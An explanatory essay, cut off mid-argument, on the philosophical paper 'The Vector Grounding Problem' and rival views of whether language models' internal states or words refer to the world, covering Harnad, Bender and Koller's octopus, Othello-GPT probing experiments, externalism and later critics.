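# "The Vector Grounding Problem" and the debate over meaning in language models

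## What does "The Vector Grounding Problem" claim, and how does it argue?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* is a paper by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière about meaning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model trained only on text has had no contact with dogs, yet it writes fluent sentences that readers take to be about them. The link to the animal might exist only in readers' minds, or the model might contain something that is about dogs however anyone reads it. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the second view for some internal states of some models. They posted a first version in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out, revised it in June 2025 and published it in February 2026.

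### From symbols to vectors

The question dates to 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a machine could have meaning that does not depend on human interpreters. AI programs of that period mostly applied explicit rules to symbols. A program might store DOG beside ANIMAL and BARKS and draw correct conclusions from them, even though it processed the symbols only by their shapes.

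Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with a person who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each character she looks up is defined only by other characters, which she has to look up in turn. She may learn perfectly which characters go with which without ever connecting them to anything that isn't a character. If she already speaks another language, she might work out what they mean as a codebreaker does, by guessing at parallels, but if Chinese is to be her first language, she has no way to do so. The symbols lack intrinsic meaning, which is the kind a state or output has independently of anyone's interpretation of it.

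Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, rather than storing symbols like DOG. They pass the vectors through many layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine the arithmetic, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. This penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1.

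This procedure makes no reference to actual dogs. The vector for "dog" ends up near the vector for "puppy" because the two words appear in similar contexts, but that is a relation between vectors, just as a dictionary relates words only to other words. The vector grounding problem is Harnad's question applied to these vectors. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated much the same worry with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate messages on a telegraph cable, and the paper is partly a reply to them.

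### Five things people mean by "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, and the paper separates five of them:

- Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as "Paris" connects to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding links a word or concept to perceptions and movements, "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
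- Relational grounding links words to other words, "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure that they have understood each other.
- Epistemic grounding links expressions to a store of facts, as when a medical program consults its database before it suggests a diagnosis.

Coelho Mollo and Millière then argue by elimination that only referential grounding connects representations to the world. A database entry must already have a meaning before it can give one to anything else. Two speakers who settle on a shared interpretation must already have thoughts that are about something. Relations among words are not enough either, because indefinitely many webs of words are internally coherent, and something outside the web has to determine which one fits our world. In each case, the grounding ends in another representation.

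Sensorimotor grounding is the hard case, because it was Harnad's own solution and because seeing a dog seems to provide the contact with the world that a text model lacks. The 2023 version describes an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its host perceives and does from birth. If engineers collected such recordings from millions of people and trained a network to predict the next few seconds of each, the network would richly link "dog" to barking, fur and the arm movements of patting. But it would have received only recordings and learned only to continue them. Linking a word to an image still leaves open what makes the image about a dog. Harnad rejects this step, and much of the later dispute goes back to it.

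The 2023 version also rejects an argument that would support its own conclusion. Experimenters had found that the geometry of a model's colour words resembles the geometry of colour itself. After a few examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could supply sensible codes for names it had not been shown. The paper argues that this resemblance is not enough to make the words refer to the colours, because structural matches are easy to find. The seven days of the week can be matched in order to the seven stripes of a rainbow, but "Tuesday" does not mean orange. A match may contribute to reference once something else fixes which domain is relevant. The authors allow one exception, for words like "and" and "or", whose place in a pattern of relations may be all the meaning they have.

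### The two conditions

The paper takes two conditions from teleosemantics, a family of theories according to which a state represents what it was selected to track. Philosophers developed these theories for animal and human minds.

The first is a causal-informational relation, a correlation with a causal basis. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges in the scene because edges activate them through a longer causal chain. But smoke doesn't represent fire, so carrying information can't be enough for representation.

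Correlation alone can't account for error, and on this view a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent. If one of those neurons fires at edges and occasionally at a sharp shadow, its firing correlates with the presence of an edge or a shadow, and so is never wrong. Firing at the shadow counts as an error only relative to what the firing is for. The second condition is therefore that the state must have a selected function, which is fixed by the past effects that explain why evolution, learning or training kept it. The neuron's wiring was kept because firing at edges helped ancestral animals see, while firing at shadows did nothing to preserve it. Its function is therefore to indicate edges, and it misrepresents when it fires at a shadow.

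### How text meets the first condition

A text-only model cannot see things such as edges, but it is trained on text written by people who can. Their perceptions, purposes and ways of classifying things affect which words occur together and in what order. For example, people write "it's raining" more often when it rains. The 2023 version gives the example of "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order of the events. Patterns in a large body of text therefore carry information about the world, and internal states that capture those patterns carry that information too.

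An obvious objection is that the chain of testimony connecting a language model to the world is very long. "The Vector Grounding Problem" responds with the example of enriched uranium. Few people who talk about it have been near any. They learned the word from teachers and newspapers, who mostly learned it from others, in a chain going back to the few people who handled the material. Their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model adds one more link to that chain.

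One could fairly object that a model which gets its reference from people has exactly the borrowed meaning that worried Harnad. The 2023 version distinguishes *how* a state came to be about uranium from *whether* it is. A pupil depends on her teacher for the ability to think about uranium, but once she has it, her thoughts are about uranium whether or not the teacher interprets them. The analogy is imperfect, since the pupil has touched and seen plenty of other things and the model has touched nothing. In a 2026 blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that this complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they do not think it breaks the causal chain. That seems right for a condition this undemanding. The argument depends mainly on the second condition.

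### Selection by preference tuning

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text. If this were the only training, an internal state might have only the function of tracking which words follow which, and its errors would be errors about words. The authors therefore need a training process in which success depends on how things are outside the text. Their main candidate is preference tuning, a later stage of training that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The 2023 version describes a procedure in which human workers rank a model's answers by norms such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores then guide the language model's further training.

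In an invented example, someone asks a pre-trained model for the capital of Australia. Ignoring other answers, the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4, because people write about Sydney more. The raters prefer "Canberra", so the scoring network learns to score it two points higher than "Sydney". In the standard formula, that gap corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent, that a rater picks "Canberra". Tuning moves the model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" are multiplied by e^(2/β). With β = 1, they rise from 0.67 to about 4.9, which gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.83 and "Sydney" 0.17.

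Suppose one of the model's internal states tracks how often a city appears in writing about its country, and another tracks where texts place the national government. Both helped the model predict text. Tuning on thousands of factual questions then weakens the first state's influence on such answers and strengthens the second's, since the second goes with the correct answer. The second state keeps its influence *because* it carries information about where governments sit, which gives it a selected function in the sense above. If it later leads the model to name Auckland as the capital of New Zealand, the model has made a mistake about New Zealand, regardless of which word might have come next in some document.

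Training rewards the answers that raters mark as true, so if the raters share a mistake, it rewards the mistake. The argument therefore depends on truth explaining a good part of the raters' preferences. It surely does for questions about capitals and dates, but may not for contested questions. The tuned model doesn't have to be reliable, as an example in the 2023 version illustrates: prey animals raise many false alarms about predators, but their alarm states still have the function of indicating predators.

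### Selection by prediction alone: Othello-GPT

The second argument is bolder because it doesn't rely on raters. Sometimes the best way to predict a text is to track whatever produced it, and in those cases prediction itself may select for states that track it. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument "more tentatively" than the first and think it is most plausible in domains with strict formal rules. Their evidence comes from small networks that learned board games.

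Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer GPT model on transcripts of Othello. In this game two players put black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. The transcripts were lists of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The model was never shown a board, given the rules or told that the squares form a grid. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for the untrained network. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of the game tree.

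To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Their best non-linear probe got a square's state (black, white or empty) wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about a quarter of the time. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent.

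A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also intervened. In the middle of a game, they altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour. The network's next predictions suited the altered board, as they should if the encoding mattered. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compare the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board over 1,000 test positions. The network made an average of 2.72 errors without intervention and 0.12 with the method of Li's team. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

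Nanda and colleagues also found out why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white, so each colour's label changes every turn. A linear probe using these categories was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, and adding a single direction to the network's activity flipped a disc with 0.10 errors on average. This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to say what such states represent, because the first experimenters had found a real encoding but described it in slightly the wrong terms.

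Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read off, and does so more often towards the end. They suggest that a nearly full board permits shortcuts. The board encoding isn't the network's only way of producing a move, though it still has an effect in endgames, where interventions left only 0.11 errors.

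Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which Millière wrote with Cameron Buckner, concludes from the interventions that the encoded board causally determines the outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the case as a compelling example of an internal model of something external. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* finds that transformers learn to link words with evidence about an environment during ordinary training. But that evidence is part of the model's input, so the result bears more on relational and sensorimotor grounding than on reference.

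The interventions on Othello-GPT show what its encoding of the board does in the finished network, whereas the paper's second condition is about why training produced that encoding. Inferring the history from the use looks safe here, because the untrained network has no such encoding, training rewarded only better predictions, and the encoding improves them. It is less clear what the network's states are about, since the 20 million games came from a program that sampled legal sequences of moves and were never played on a physical board. The 2023 version of the paper accepts this and holds that a game has its own world of pieces and positions, which is not part of language. One can agree and still doubt how far the case extends, because Othello's rules and the list of moves completely determine the board, whereas what people write about dogs does not completely determine the facts about them.

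### What follows, and what does not

If what a machine's states represent depends on their history, two identical machines can differ in what they represent. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of a tuned chatbot's parameters. The copy would answer every question as the original does, but training would not have selected any of its states for anything, so on this account they would not be about anything. Many people find that hard to accept. Teleosemantics has long faced the same objection over an imaginary person assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and its defenders generally accept the result in order to keep their account of error.

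The paper also concludes that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are not necessary if text-only models can meet both conditions. To show that they are not sufficient, the 2023 version cites CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP connects words to images, but the paper identifies nothing in its training that would give its states the function of representing the world accurately. The 2023 version also cites SayCan, a robot that used a language model to break a request like "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot's successes and failures never altered the language model, so the body added nothing to what the model's states were about. A virtual agent that learned object names through rewards for picking up the right object does qualify as grounded, because its success in the virtual world shaped its states.

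Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system can have states with content without having a mind, a grasp of language or consciousness. Neurons that represent edges, for example, have no knowledge of edges. The argument is therefore not a claim that language models understand what they write.

### The versions of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The final version appeared on 27 February 2026 in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, volume 7, pages 1 to 28. It is part of a special issue that, as Sprevak and Fallon explain in *Intro to the Symposium*, aims to clarify the concept of representation and its correct use in neuroscience and AI. The published article has the same abstract as the June 2025 revision, and both differ more from the 2023 text than from each other.

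In 2023, "The Vector Grounding Problem" stated the second condition more loosely. It referred to "historical relations" and allowed that learning might be enough without any process of selection. The later abstract explicitly names teleosemantics and requires a history of selection that has given the states their function.

The supporting arguments also changed. Preference tuning came first in 2023 and still does in the 2026 post, where the authors call the appeal to fine-tuning their "most straightforward argument". The second argument in 2023 was about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. The authors thought that such a prompt could set a standard of truth for the length of the exchange. Pre-training came last, as a speculation about games, with Othello-GPT in a footnote. The 2026 post drops in-context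 learning and uses the board-game research to support a separate second argument. Critics who wrote before mid-2025 were therefore responding to a version of the paper with a weaker second condition and one more argument.

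## How does its answer to the octopus argument differ from the other answers?

The octopus argument predates ChatGPT by more than two years. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed it at fellow researchers who described models such as BERT and GPT-2 as understanding language. They conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. The people who have tried to block that conclusion deny different steps of the argument, so it helps to take the steps apart:

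1. Form is whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. It consists of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intention, something a speaker wants to get across to a hearer by using *e*. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*.
3. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training supplies expressions and no intentions.
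4. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to work out which intentions go with them.
5. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller place a standing meaning between the expression and the intention, and it stays the same whenever people use the expression. A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants a hand tucked inside the coat, and the listener must work that out from the name's standing meaning and the situation. Standing meanings connect to the world too, since there must be some way to test them for truth. Bender and Koller claim that text alone is not enough to learn these either. That claim isn't about intentions, so a critic who sets intentions aside still has to answer it.

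The octopus thought experiment supports the fourth step. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea for help, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They argue that as long as the replies satisfied A, she was supplying their meaning herself, because she assumed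 the writer meant something by them, as people who write English usually do.

A second thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but nothing in its training links the code to the results of running it, so asking it to execute a program would be unfair. Bender and Koller think text models similarly have nothing that links text to the world. They grant that real code collections include unit tests, which list the correct outputs for given inputs, and that a learner able to recognise these tests would have partial grounding. They also say their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on more than form, for example on reading-comprehension datasets with labels that state how one text relates to another.

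### What Coelho Mollo and Millière change

In both the 2023 and 2025 versions of "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière leave communicative intention out of the octopus story. They regard it as part of the more complex question of comprehension and communication, and they want to settle the more basic question of whether anything in the model is about the world. In their version, the octopus also goes undetected. They reason that chatbots already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so a superintelligent octopus should do better still.

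Assuming that the octopus succeeds isolates the question of intrinsic meaning, because mistakes in its messages can no longer settle it. It also removes the prediction that the octopus would fail, which is the part of the original argument that experiments could refute. Chatbots are not a clean test of that prediction, because they have been through preference tuning and Bender and Koller were writing about systems that only predict strings. Models with pre-training alone would provide better evidence. Bender and Koller thought that such a system would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with people's new intentions. Othello-GPT made legal moves in openings missing from its training data, which suggests that prediction can produce something more compact than a memorised list, at least in a small closed domain.

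Coelho Mollo and Millière also dispute the separation of form from meaning. The arrangement of words often reflects the arrangement of what they describe, even though linguists since Ferdinand de Saussure have mostly treated the link between a word's form and its meaning as arbitrary. English speakers say "here and there", with the nearer place first, and the grammar of "If you study hard, you will pass the exam" reflects a dependence between two events. Bender and Koller could accept this. They say that whatever the octopus learned is a reflection of what A and B meant, and deny only that a reflection is enough. Someone who knows that the verbs of "veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered") follow the order of events still doesn't know what the events were. This evidence therefore supports the paper's condition about information but gives little support to its condition about selected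 function.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" mostly answers a related argument rather than Bender and Koller's own. Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn which intentions people express. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some of a model's states are about the world, but take no position on whether it understands, so both conclusions could be right. The paper's main argument is also about models tuned on human ratings. Raters who prefer true answers to false ones add information that goes beyond form, so these models seem to fall under Bender and Koller's own exemption for systems trained on more than form. Only the paper's more tentative argument, that pre-training on text alone can be enough to connect words to the world, contradicts them directly.

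The octopus has had only the equivalent of pre-training. "The Vector Grounding Problem" implies that its internal states carry information about coconuts, by way of the castaways, but nobody has ever corrected it for a false reply. Whether its messages are about coconuts therefore depends on the weaker of the paper's two arguments. The case that they are would be stronger if A reported that her catapult had collapsed and the octopus changed its later replies as a result.

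### Meaning from relations alone

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), reject the second step instead. Their view, as Lederman and Mahowald summarise it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), is that meaning consists in the relations among concepts in a conceptual space, and that models clearly capture many such relations, both of inference and of similarity. On this conceptual role theory, "uranium" means something in a model if the model links it in the right ways to "metal", "radioactive" and "reactor". The octopus can have all of these links without any contact with the things the words refer to.

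Coelho Mollo and Millière call this relational grounding, and they think it is enough for only a few words, such as "and". Anyone who can infer "it rained" and "it snowed" from "it rained and it snowed", and the reverse, fully understands "and". The same may hold for "but" and "therefore". Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether such words refer to anything. "Uranium" needs more than relational grounding because it refers to a metal.

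Piantadosi and Hill put "without reference" in their title, so pointing out that relations don't secure reference can't refute them. The more serious difficulty for their view is explaining error. Suppose a model links "uranium" to the wrong melting point. If the word's meaning is just its set of links, it is hard to say why this is a mistake about uranium rather than a slightly different concept. A defender could call some links central and others incidental, but would need a further argument to show that the central ones single out the metal.

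### Words with a past

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from a man named Luke who has read exactly one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke texts the claim to a friend while some ants happen to trace the same words in the sand. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. The history of the name's use connects Luke's word to Peano, through the writer of the sentence and many others before them.

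This is externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and community as well as the speaker's mind. Its best-known illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the rivers hold a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before modern chemistry, people on both planets would draw the same inferences with the word "water", but the word would refer to XYZ on Twin Earth and to H₂O on Earth, because those are the liquids in the two words' histories. The example therefore also counts against conceptual role as a theory of reference.

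Externalism, applied to language models, makes the fourth step of the octopus argument true but irrelevant. Nobody can work out from the form of "Peano" whom it refers to, but nobody has to, because the words in the training text already have referents. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words *stand* in the right relation to things, and they observe that Bender and Koller ask instead whether a model can *learn* that relation. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and they find the usual reasons for excluding it weak. For example, if membership requires drawing the normal inferences from a word, models should be able to do so, since connections between words are what they learn best.

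Intention is a harder requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke's account of names, which held that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. They leave open whether models have such intentions. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that reference does not need any intentions that models lack, even assuming that they have no mental states like ours. On Koch's view, training preserves the reference of names and of "paradigm terms", words whose reference depends on sample cases.

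### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because of what she thinks and intends. When a faulty photocopier duplicates her page by accident, the copied word also refers to him, but derivatively.

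Models also write new sentences, which copying can't explain. A program that draws single words at random from a library produces words that refer, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the string as a whole would mean nothing. A program that takes that sentence and swaps in another name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564", produces a meaningful falsehood because it reliably preserves the structure of what it was given. Preserving grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical. Lederman and Mahowald propose that models preserve intelligibility, even without preference tuning, so that they produce intelligible text when given intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish when given gibberish.

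Lederman and Mahowald take the 2023 version of "The Vector Grounding Problem" to say that current models are grounded, essentially, if and only if they have had preference tuning. They are right about the "if", but the "only if" is too strong, even with "essentially", because the 2023 text says that tuned models *at least* qualify, and its arguments from in-context learning and pre-training leave other routes open. They mention only prompts without examples, which the 2023 text treats less confidently than prompts with examples. Their objection still holds after this correction. A model that has only been pre-trained writes sentences using Shakespeare's name that look just as meaningful as a tuned model's, and it seems odd that only the tuned model's should be about him. The 2025 version's argument from pre-training helps little here, since Elizabethan biography is not much like the board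 game Othello.

The library view also has a difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", a figure of the French Revolution who served on the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably no text in the training data uses it for him, so the model had no such use to copy. Nor does the reference seem to derive from the person who wrote the prompt, since the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for him. Some theories attribute beliefs and intentions to anything whose behaviour is well explained by having them. On those theories,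 the example is evidence that language models have beliefs and intentions, and if they do, even Bender and Koller's definition of meaning would no longer obviously exclude them.

One exchange is thin evidence for that conclusion, and Lederman and Mahowald say that the reliability of the behaviour needs more study. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 text suggests a less dramatic explanation: the prompt explicitly required true facts, and that requirement may itself set a standard of truth for the answer.

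### What history leaves open

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's natural history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. Because water contains oxygen, every event in the history of "water" that involved H₂O also involved oxygen, and a chain of uses that leads back to one leads back to the other. History can explain why our word doesn't refer to XYZ, which was never here, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Deferring to experts leaves the same problem for their use of the word, because chemists apply "water" loosely when they want a warm bath for a flask and more strictly when they run an experiment sensitive to isotopes. The problem also arises for "enriched uranium", since every sample in the history of the phrase also contained uranium-238.

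This seems right about history alone, but the problem isn't special to machines, since Luke couldn't solve it either. The people who established the word must have settled what it refers to, and later users inherit that reference. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, a photocopier inherits it too, without intending anything. The remaining question is whether inheriting a reference requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that if it doesn't, or if models can have that intention, nothing in principle stops models from inheriting reference. Selected function might also help with the puzzle, because tuning rewards "water boils at 100 degrees", which is true of water but false of oxygen.

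Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the whole approach from the internalist side, which looks for meaning in the mind's own structures. They say externalism works for names and words for substances, but "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object, and "here" in a chatbot's answer doesn't pick out a place. Their more fundamental objection follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that people, rather than words, refer to things, and a model lacks the mental structures people use to refer. But they hesitate to deny that a model's output has any connection to the world, because then a false statement in a machine-written biography would be false only under some reader's interpretation. As a compromise, they propose that a model's text can be *about* electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to them.

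Baggio and Murphy extend the criticism in one sentence to Lederman and Mahowald and to the 2023 version of "The Vector Grounding Problem", but it only partly applies. Coelho Mollo and Millière assign content first to internal states and only then to words, so the complaint that models split words into tokens with no history of their own does little to weaken their account. The 2025 version also discusses "democracy", as an idea that people acquire through social practices rather than by contact with an object. The word "here" is harder for any account that relies on the past, because what it refers to depends on where the speaker is now.

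### One sentence about uranium

Suppose a language model writes: "Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium."

| Account | What bears the meaning | What supplies it | Does pre-training alone give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | The sentence, paired with an intention | A speaker with something to get across | No; the reader supplies it |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Internal states, then the words they produce | Information passed on through text, plus selected function | Doubtful for uranium, likelier for board games |
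| Piantadosi and Hill | Concepts in the model | Their relations to one another | Yes, if it captures the relations |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The word "uranium" | The word's history in a community | Yes, if the model belongs to the community |
| Lederman and Mahowald, library view | The printed words and sentence | Causal links to what human authors wrote | Yes, derivatively |
| Baggio and Murphy | People's use of words | Mental structures that link language to the world | No reference, though the text can be about uranium |

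A thought experiment in the 2025 version of "The Vector Grounding Problem" shows a further difference between these accounts. In it, pre-training alone happens to give one model the same parameters that another reached only after preference tuning, so both produce the sentence about uranium through the same calculations. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that any content a state in the second model has because of tuning is missing from the same state in the first. For Piantadosi and Hill, the models cannot differ, because they contain the same relations. Mandelkern and Linzen also have no reason to treat the models differently, because both learned the word from the same community. However, their theory covers only the word in the text and leaves open whether anything inside either model is about uranium.

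## What have critics objected, and do the replies work?

Most critics responded to the 2023 version of "The Vector Grounding Problem". The 2025 revision replies by name to only one of the critics discussed here, Jumbly Grindrod. The best available replies to the other critics' objections come from arguments elsewhere in the paper or from other philosophers.

### Direct and indirect grounding

In June, Harnad responded with a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), which comments line by line on the paper's abstract; he had only skimmed the rest. He objects that "The Vector Grounding Problem" misses the difference between direct and indirect grounding. "Apple" is directly grounded for a person who can recognise and handle apples. A word is indirectly grounded if the person learned it through other words, as someone who can pick out horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "striped horse".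 Most words need only indirect grounding. Harnad cites his own work on dictionaries, which found that about 1,000 words are enough to learn all the others through definitions alone. But those 1,000 can't also be learned from definitions alone, because the definitions would be circular.

People blind from birth know a good deal about colour, which looks like a counterexample. Harnad replies that they understand sighted people's explanations because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience, and that they don't rely on the sighted people's experience for grounding. A text-only model has no words grounded in this way. Harnad thinks that a language model that was also a robot, and learned to recognise and handle things for itself, would have a chance of grounding its words.

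Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a sensory representation needs its own link to the world, and that if it has one because it resembles an apple, the resemblance provides the grounding. This is a fair criticism of Harnad's 1990 proposal, which relied on internal images and categories. It is less effective against the blog post, which treats grounding as an ability to deal with apples themselves, not representations of them. But that ability doesn't supply a standard of error. A robot that picks up wax apples as readily as real ones might be bad at recognising apples or good at recognising apple-shaped things, and something like a selected function is needed to decide which. Harnad's condition therefore seems to depend on Coelho Mollo and Millière's, though this doesn't show that their condition is sufficient without his.

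I think the real disagreement is about *who* has to have had the direct contact.

The 2025 version calls a representation non-basic if its content comes from other contentful states, and basic if it doesn't. It classes a model's states about uranium as non-basic, since their connection to uranium runs through people. Harnad requires every speaker to have some directly grounded words of her own, while Coelho Mollo and Millière let other people supply the contact with the world. Harnad's circle of definitions doesn't settle this disagreement. It shows that nobody could come to *understand* all her words through other words, but the paper makes no claim about what words mean *to* the model, which is Harnad's stated concern. The paper's position also has a difficulty, because philosophers developed the two conditions to explain basic content, and the paper applies them to states it counts as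 non-basic.

### Can fine-tuning make the difference?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes the two conditions as given and doubts that language models meet the second. To argue that pre-training doesn't meet it, he imagines a model trained on a large body of text in an elaborate artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would presumably become good at predicting the next token, so success at prediction doesn't require states about the world. "The Vector Grounding Problem" can accept this, because it claims only that prediction selects for such states in limited domains where something outside the text gave it its structure, as the rules of Othello do for lists of moves. Grindrod's artificial text has no such outside source of structure.

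He objects that it would be odd for preference tuning, "a relatively marginal procedure", to make the difference between having content and lacking it. Before anyone had fine-tuned GPT-3, people could use it as a chatbot, and it outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. Abilities like these make people ask whether models mean anything, and tuning contributes little to them.

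In the 2025 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a system impressive is a separate question from what gives its states content. Many simple organisms have states with content, and an impressive system might have none. Tuning can introduce a standard of factual accuracy even if it adds little skill. This reply works as an answer to Grindrod's argument.

The small size of the change also creates a problem, because a state that tuning merely left alone has gained no function from it. "The Vector Grounding Problem" concedes part of this in a footnote, which limits the claim to domains where tuning emphasised factual accuracy. If raters checked answers about capitals but never about Elizabethan poets, the model might have states about Canberra and none about Shakespeare. It might have both if tuning strengthened some general machinery for recalling facts. The reach of the first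 argument depends on which of these happens, and that is an empirical question.

Grindrod proposes changing the metasemantics, the theory of what makes a state or expression have the meaning it has. He tries two theories of linguistic meaning because he thinks such theories suit language models better than theories of mental content do.

The first comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to this information. Consumers only take it up, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod counts language models as consumers of every name. As evidence that they have absorbed the relevant information, he cites studies in which models with only pre-training showed promise at labelling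 names by type, such as the person, place and organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". He drops Evans's further requirement that a speaker intend to take part in the practice.

The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, is a form of teleosemantics for language. On this theory, speakers keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speaker and hearer, and a particular use is meaningful if that usefulness helps to explain why the word appeared. The usefulness of words explains nothing about letters that an ant happens to trace in the sand, and little about the output of a program that looks only at the previous word. Grindrod thinks a large model is different because its training made it sensitive to the conditions in which people use each word.

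On both theories, the sentences of an untuned model have meaning, which avoids the oddity he complained of. But these are theories of what outputs mean, not of what internal states represent. A consumer's word "uranium" can refer to uranium even if nothing inside the consumer represents it, so Grindrod could be right about outputs and Coelho Mollo and Millière about internal states.

### Truth or approval

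Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, approaches language models as a philosopher of science would approach a climate model, by asking what they are models *of*. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers have constructed, and that people use them mostly to generate fictitious examples of it. He rejects the view that they represent the structure of natural languages or the world. His claim is about the model as a whole, so it does not directly contradict a claim about its internal states. But it suggests a rival account, in which tuning perhaps selects for states that track which answers people find appropriate.

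The 2025 version avoids the problem in its main example by having judges rank answers solely on truthfulness. But real raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers and prefer the true answer in 950, but in the other 50 they share a misconception and prefer the false one. A state that tracked the truth would have favoured the raters' choice in 950 pairs, while a state that tracked their beliefs would have favoured it in all 1,000.

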